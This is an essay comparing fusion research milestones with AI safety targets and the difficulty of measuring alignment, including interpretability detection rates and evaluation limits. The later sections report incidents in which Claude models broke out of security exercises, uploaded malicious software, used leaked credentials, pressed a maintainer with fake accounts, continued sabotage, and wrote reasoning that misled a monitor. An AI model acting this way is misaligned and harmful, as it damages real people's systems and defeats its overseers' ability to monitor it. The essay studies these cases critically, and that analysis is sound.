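The US Department of Energy judges fusion companies in smaller steps. Under its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, it agrees on milestones with each company in advance and pays only after the company reaches one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy* contrasts this with ordinary grants and argues that it exposes taxpayers to little risk. Commonwealth takes part in the programme and wants it to grow, but the point is sound, because a company that misses a milestone bears the cost of that step.

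The department chose eight companies in 2023 but did not announce until June 2024 that it had finished negotiating milestones with them. *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (Nuclear News, 2025) called these "protracted negotiations over program metrics". A year after the announcement, the department invited new teams to apply.

By January 2025, several of the companies had completed early milestones in science and technology, according to the Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025). Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* reports that the company has now cleared five. The first three concerned SPARC, and the other two were a preliminary design for the company's power plant, ARC, and a plan for developing the technology. In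 June 2026 the department approved a preliminary design from Xcimer, a laser fusion company. By October, Xcimer had agreed terms for up to $30.5 million more, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). The department's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* also set aside support for the later work of teams that had met their earlier goals.

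These milestones have caused little public argument, partly because they are such modest claims. A design review can establish that a design is complete and sensible, but not that the plasma will behave as the designers expect. The Congressional Research Service's (2026) conditions for commercial fusion include a reaction that releases more energy than it takes in and a plant that converts this energy into a useful form. In February 2026, the Service knew of one project that claimed to have partly met the first condition and none that had met the second.

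Companies also help choose the milestones the government will test them on. They know their own machines best, so they can suggest milestones that address real risks, as Commonwealth did when it tested its magnets before building SPARC. But they can also suggest milestones they are already confident of reaching, and payment on completion does not prevent this and may encourage it. Because each company has its own list, reaching five milestones at one company may mean more or less than reaching five at another.

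Design changes pose a further difficulty, one the department has met before. A change to NIF's hohlraum undid several objectives already met on Nova. A fusion company that changes its design after collecting a payment could similarly have a milestone on record for a machine it no longer intends to build.

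## Milestones in AI safety research

Fusion researchers broadly agree that they are working towards a plant that sells electricity, and quantum researchers towards a computer that runs long programs correctly, though both groups argue about milestones. AI safety researchers have no such end product to aim for. Much of their work concerns alignment, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Judging whether a model did so in one task is fairly easy, but saying what would count as solving alignment in general is much harder.

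### What solving alignment would mean

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines what would count as solving the problem for superintelligent AI, meaning systems far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. By his definition, people will have solved it if they build superintelligent agents, learn to use those agents' main abilities safely, and achieve two goals. The first, "safety", is to avoid a loss of control, in which AIs seek power against the intentions of their users and designers until they dominate the planet. The second, "benefits", is for people to gain access to most of the good that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases.

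The last two conditions distinguish solving the problem from easier ways of surviving it. People "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and "handle" it if they build them but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematics. They might also give up the benefits for safety, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure" and would accept if necessary.

Carlsmith's definition is deliberately modest. A solution need not work for still more powerful systems, keep up with reckless competitors, or last. One company could solve the problem in his sense shortly before another company's AI caused a catastrophe. He accepts this because he mainly wants safe, superintelligent help with the harder versions of the problem. His "solution" is more like fusion ignition than like a power plant. His earlier definition, in a post also called *What is it to solve the alignment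 problem?*, required only "some significant portion" of the benefits from some of the agents.

In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a solution has to include a case strong enough to persuade machine learning and AI safety researchers that the problem is solved. This requires people to know they have solved it and to persuade others, whereas they could reach the state of the world Carlsmith describes without knowing it.

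Carlsmith's account doesn't provide a test, and half of what it requires is that a catastrophe not happen. OpenAI's relies on a community's judgment, but a community can be wrong, or divided as physicists still are over quantum advantage. The committee that reviewed the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in 1997 had a similar problem with the word "ignition", and solved it by choosing a ratio that anyone could calculate. Alignment researchers have not agreed on such a ratio.

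### Three targets

OpenAI and two other organisations have still set themselves targets with deadlines. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. ARIA is a British government agency that funds high-risk research.

| Target | Wording | Judge | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" | the machine learning and safety community | July 2027 | team disbanded in May 2024 |
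| Amodei, April 2025 | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | not stated | "by 2027" | not demonstrated |
| ARIA, 2024 | a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain | mostly other teams in the programme | end of the programme | replaced |
| ARIA, May 2026 | "credible proof points" for AI-assisted verification | users, who can compare the results with existing methods | end of 2027 | in progress |

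OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host summarised the plan as building a trustworthy researcher of this kind and using it to solve the rest of the problem. The company would first develop a way to train the AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would then search the AI for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

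OpenAI never listed the "core" challenges, so it could have called any problem that remained in 2027 peripheral. Its promise of resources was easier to check, but also ambiguous. It dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

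About half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. The four-year target therefore lapsed without a scientific test. NIF's failure to achieve ignition by 2012 showed that its simulations were wrong, but the end of Superalignment is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough.

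Amodei's target concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares the long-run aim to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Researchers have learned to find "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and "circuits", chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. By April 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion or more, so the researchers had probably found a few per cent at most.

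Amodei gave two timelines in the same essay. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but he would "bet strongly" on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two are compatible if the first is an ambition, or refers to simpler models or easier problems. Amodei did not explain the difference, and a reader who remembers only the earlier date will expect reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI several years before he forecast it. "By 2027" could also mean the beginning of the year or the end.

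The best public evidence on progress comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository used by Python programmers. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

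Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When its researchers later examined the model's internal activity, they found only weak evidence that the model's stated beliefs differed from its internal state, even though they knew which moments to examine. One missed problem does not disprove a claim about "most" problems, but the target also includes the word "reliably", and Anthropic has not published a result that meets it.

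### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, began with the most exact idea of safety of the three. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its founding plan, contrasted two kinds of claim. An ordinary evaluation runs a model on a finite set of questions and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds in every situation of a specified kind:

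for every starting condition C in the set I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

The set I can be infinite, so nobody could establish this by testing every case. Instead, AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid. Other AI systems would search for a proof that an AI controller stays within agreed limits, and a small, simple program would check the proof. One possible limit was that the controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been safe had it done nothing.

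Such a proof applies to the mathematical model of the grid, and to the real grid only as far as the two match. Microsoft's estimate of false passes for its topological wires depended on simulations in the same way. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proofs do more of the checking, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit with great care.

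ARIA's 2024 goal was specific for a research programme. It wanted to show that AI with such guarantees could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Under Dalrymple's plan, the teams building applications would write the tests for the machine-learning work, users across the programme would review the interfaces, and ARIA would judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's results. These judges had a practical interest in the outcome, though most of them depended on the same funder.

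In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work to its verification tools. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, it also gave up on building a timely international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such safeguards. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

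The new aim has a good precedent in a DARPA programme that produced software with mathematical proofs of correctness. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand takes too long for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total, to test whether AI can write the proofs for software and hardware in real use.

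ARIA handled the change better than some of the fusion programmes. It published its reasons, kept the old plan online, and changed the goal because of outside events rather than to rescue a disappointing result. But the new goal is easier to meet. "Credible proof points" has no threshold, and Ammann plans to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". Recalibrating is sensible when the tools improve every few months, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging whether the programme has failed.

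### "Reliably detect most model problems"

None of the three organisations based its target on a comparison with fusion or quantum computing. ARIA draws its comparison with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers already work to numerical safety standards. The comparisons and calculations in the rest of this section are inferences from the cases described earlier.

Amodei's phrase leaves open which problems count, what detection rate is required beyond the implied half, which model the method must work on, and who will check the result. A tool that found every case of flattery but missed deliberate deception might still find "most" problems. A method that works on a medium-sized Claude may not work on a larger one or on another company's model.

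The word "most" also implies a known total. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate what share a tool has found. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting problems themselves. Amodei described an early exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

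Suppose that Anthropic repeated this with 60 different planted problems and its tool found all of them. If the tool misses a share *m* of such problems, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, makes that chance one in 20:

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The test would therefore show that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Microsoft used a stricter convention for its wires, which would give a limit of 6 per cent here. A single miss among the 60 would raise the 5 per cent limit to nearly 8 per cent. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted problems without a miss.

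By the same formula, finding all five of five planted problems would show a miss rate of at most 45 per cent. That is enough to claim that a tool detects "most" problems of that kind, so the target is easy to meet unless "reliably" is defined with a number.

The formula also assumes that the 60 problems are a random sample of those the tool will meet in use. Sixty variations on one flaw would be closer to a single test. Even a varied set covers only problems that someone thought of planting, and training a flaw into a model on purpose may leave clearer traces than a flaw that arises by accident. If a share *s* of real problems resembles the planted ones, and the tool might miss all the others, the limit on its overall miss rate becomes

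(1 − *s*) + 0.049*s*

If *s* is 80 per cent, the limit is 24 per cent. If *s* is 50 per cent, the limit is 52 per cent, and the perfect score no longer supports even the word "most". The test itself provides no information about *s*.

Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's researchers had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. But they had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. They have since added one, though the next serious problem may also appear in a situation that no test covers.

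The tool must also not flag sound models, since a tool that flagged every model would find all 60 planted problems. As with Microsoft's protocol, even a low false alarm rate would make many alarms wrong if real flaws were rare. Measuring that rate requires models known to be sound, but nobody can guarantee that a model without a planted flaw has no other flaws. An unexpected alarm could therefore be a false alarm or the discovery of a real flaw, which is another instance of the experimenter's regress.

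Google faced a similar gap in 2019, when it estimated the scores of its hardest circuits from simplified ones, but it had two advantages that a safety team lacks. The error rates of individual gates supported the estimate, and better algorithms later let other researchers check it directly. A safety team has no theory that predicts how well a tool that finds planted flaws will find natural ones. Later incidents can reveal flaws the tool missed, but no future computer will produce a complete list of the natural flaws.

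### Where the physics cases do not carry over

Rates of AI misbehaviour from different tests cannot be converted into one another as fusion gains can. Physicists measure energy in joules at both NIF and a tokamak. Gains calculated at different system boundaries vary enormously, but physicists can convert between them using known efficiencies. In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. In a different, fully simulated exercise that Anthropic built after its own incidents, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

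Both figures are correct, but each is a rate for only one set of situations. Calculating an overall rate would require knowing how often each situation occurs in use. Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent a system's behaviour after release as "an open research problem".

A fusion milestone is also a claim that something happened, while a safety milestone is often a claim that something does not happen. One shot showed that NIF could ignite a capsule, and the failed repeats did not change that. But one bad run can refute a safety claim of this kind, even after a thousand clean runs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reported no confirmed instances of sabotage in the models they tested, which is useful evidence about those models in those tests. As Dalrymple had argued two years earlier, however, an evaluation that finds no problem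 gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test.

A model can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's exercise in simulation with several companies' models. Some models that did not complete the attack explained that it would be harmful or outside the task, while others cited practical obstacles. Simply counting completed attacks does not distinguish these cases, although a more capable model might overcome the obstacles.

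AI systems also keep changing. Deuterium and tritium react today as they did in 1958, so fusion researchers can build on old measurements. In quantum computing, the rival classical methods improve, but a published result about a chip remains true of that chip. A safety result also remains true of the model tested, but people soon stop using that model. Nor do results improve steadily from one model to the next. AISI ran tests that placed models partway through an act of sabotage. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage 3 per cent of the time, Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, did so 7 per cent of the time. Anyone setting a target like Amodei's therefore has to specify whether it covers the models of 2025, those of 2027, or whichever is newest.

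### When the model recognises a test

Unlike a plasma, an AI model can pick up signs that it is being tested and change its behavior in response. One worry is that it will behave well only while people are checking. AISI's findings of October 2026 show that a model can also mistake a real situation for a test and behave badly. During the July exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In simulated reruns, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

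A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in use, and evaluators do not know in advance which will happen. This makes even improved results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's own experiments were also simulations, so they have the same limitation.

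Asking what the model believed does not settle the matter. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with changes that made the real internet easier to recognise. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Its written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which accepted the claim that nothing was real.

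Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This rule is sound because it stops developers from dismissing every test failure as play-acting. A safety milestone would have to rely on good behaviour in tests, and there is no matching rule for that.

### The cost of a false success

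ZETA's mistaken announcement in 1958 embarrassed British science, and Google's estimate of 10,000 years harmed nobody. A mistaken safety milestone could do much more damage, because developers would use it to decide what to release. Amodei expects tests based on the "brain scan" to play a key part in how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. If a tool misses 5 per cent of dangerous flaws and developers screen 20 dangerously flawed models, on average one will pass, and people will be less careful with it because it has been certified.

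A fusion programme can also fail many times before it succeeds. NIF's capsules failed to ignite for over a decade, and its scientists learned something from each failure without putting the public at risk. Safety researchers can learn the same way from contained tests and from mistakes with limited consequences, as Anthropic and AISI did in 2026. They may not be able to with a system powerful enough to cause the loss of control that Carlsmith describes. The standard of proof for such a system should therefore be higher than for a breakeven claim, although the available evidence is weaker.

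### Whether to set dates

The main argument for dated goals in safety research is that an answer may be useless if it comes after people need it. Fusion power, by contrast, would be almost as welcome in 2060 as in 2040. OpenAI set a four-year goal in 2023, when it believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In 2025, Amodei thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and described interpretability as in a race with it.

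Dates also let outsiders check whether an organisation has kept its commitments. Fortune could report that OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power because OpenAI had published how much it would provide and over what period. A missed date can also be informative. OpenAI wrote that if it did not become highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help the community "plan appropriately". Such findings would have been valuable, but the team did not last long enough to produce them.

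But nobody can schedule a discovery, as the Trivelpiece panel argued when NIF missed its deadline. A deadline also creates pressure to declare success, and vague terms such as "core challenges" and "most problems" make it easy to do so. Amodei himself opposed making AI "MRI" scans a legal requirement, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". If the method is too immature for legislators to define a passing result, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether Anthropic had met its 2027 goal.

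A more basic objection is that a deadline for safety treats the pace of other AI development as fixed. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded to the Superalignment announcement by calling for a halt. On that view, developers should wait until the safety work is finished, however long it takes. Carlsmith, who is willing to delay or give up some benefits, leans the same way. Anthropic does too, though more cautiously. In September 2026 it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development".

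Waiting works only if competitors wait too. Amodei argued that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, rivalry would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He hoped export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability. If he is right about the rivalry, researchers will face a deadline that depends on how fast AI advances, whether or not they set one themselves.

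Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. An organisation can reasonably promise to spend a certain sum, or to run a test and publish the result, by a given date. It could, for example, commit to a blind trial on 60 planted problems, designed and scored by outsiders. Anthropic took a step towards outside scrutiny in 2026 by giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, wide access to its staff and records for an independent investigation of the incidents. It is much harder to justify a promise that the trial will succeed, or that a model will be safe to release, by a given date. NNSA learned this distinction at NIF, where it missed its first deadline, for achieving ignition, and then set another for finding out whether ignition was possible.
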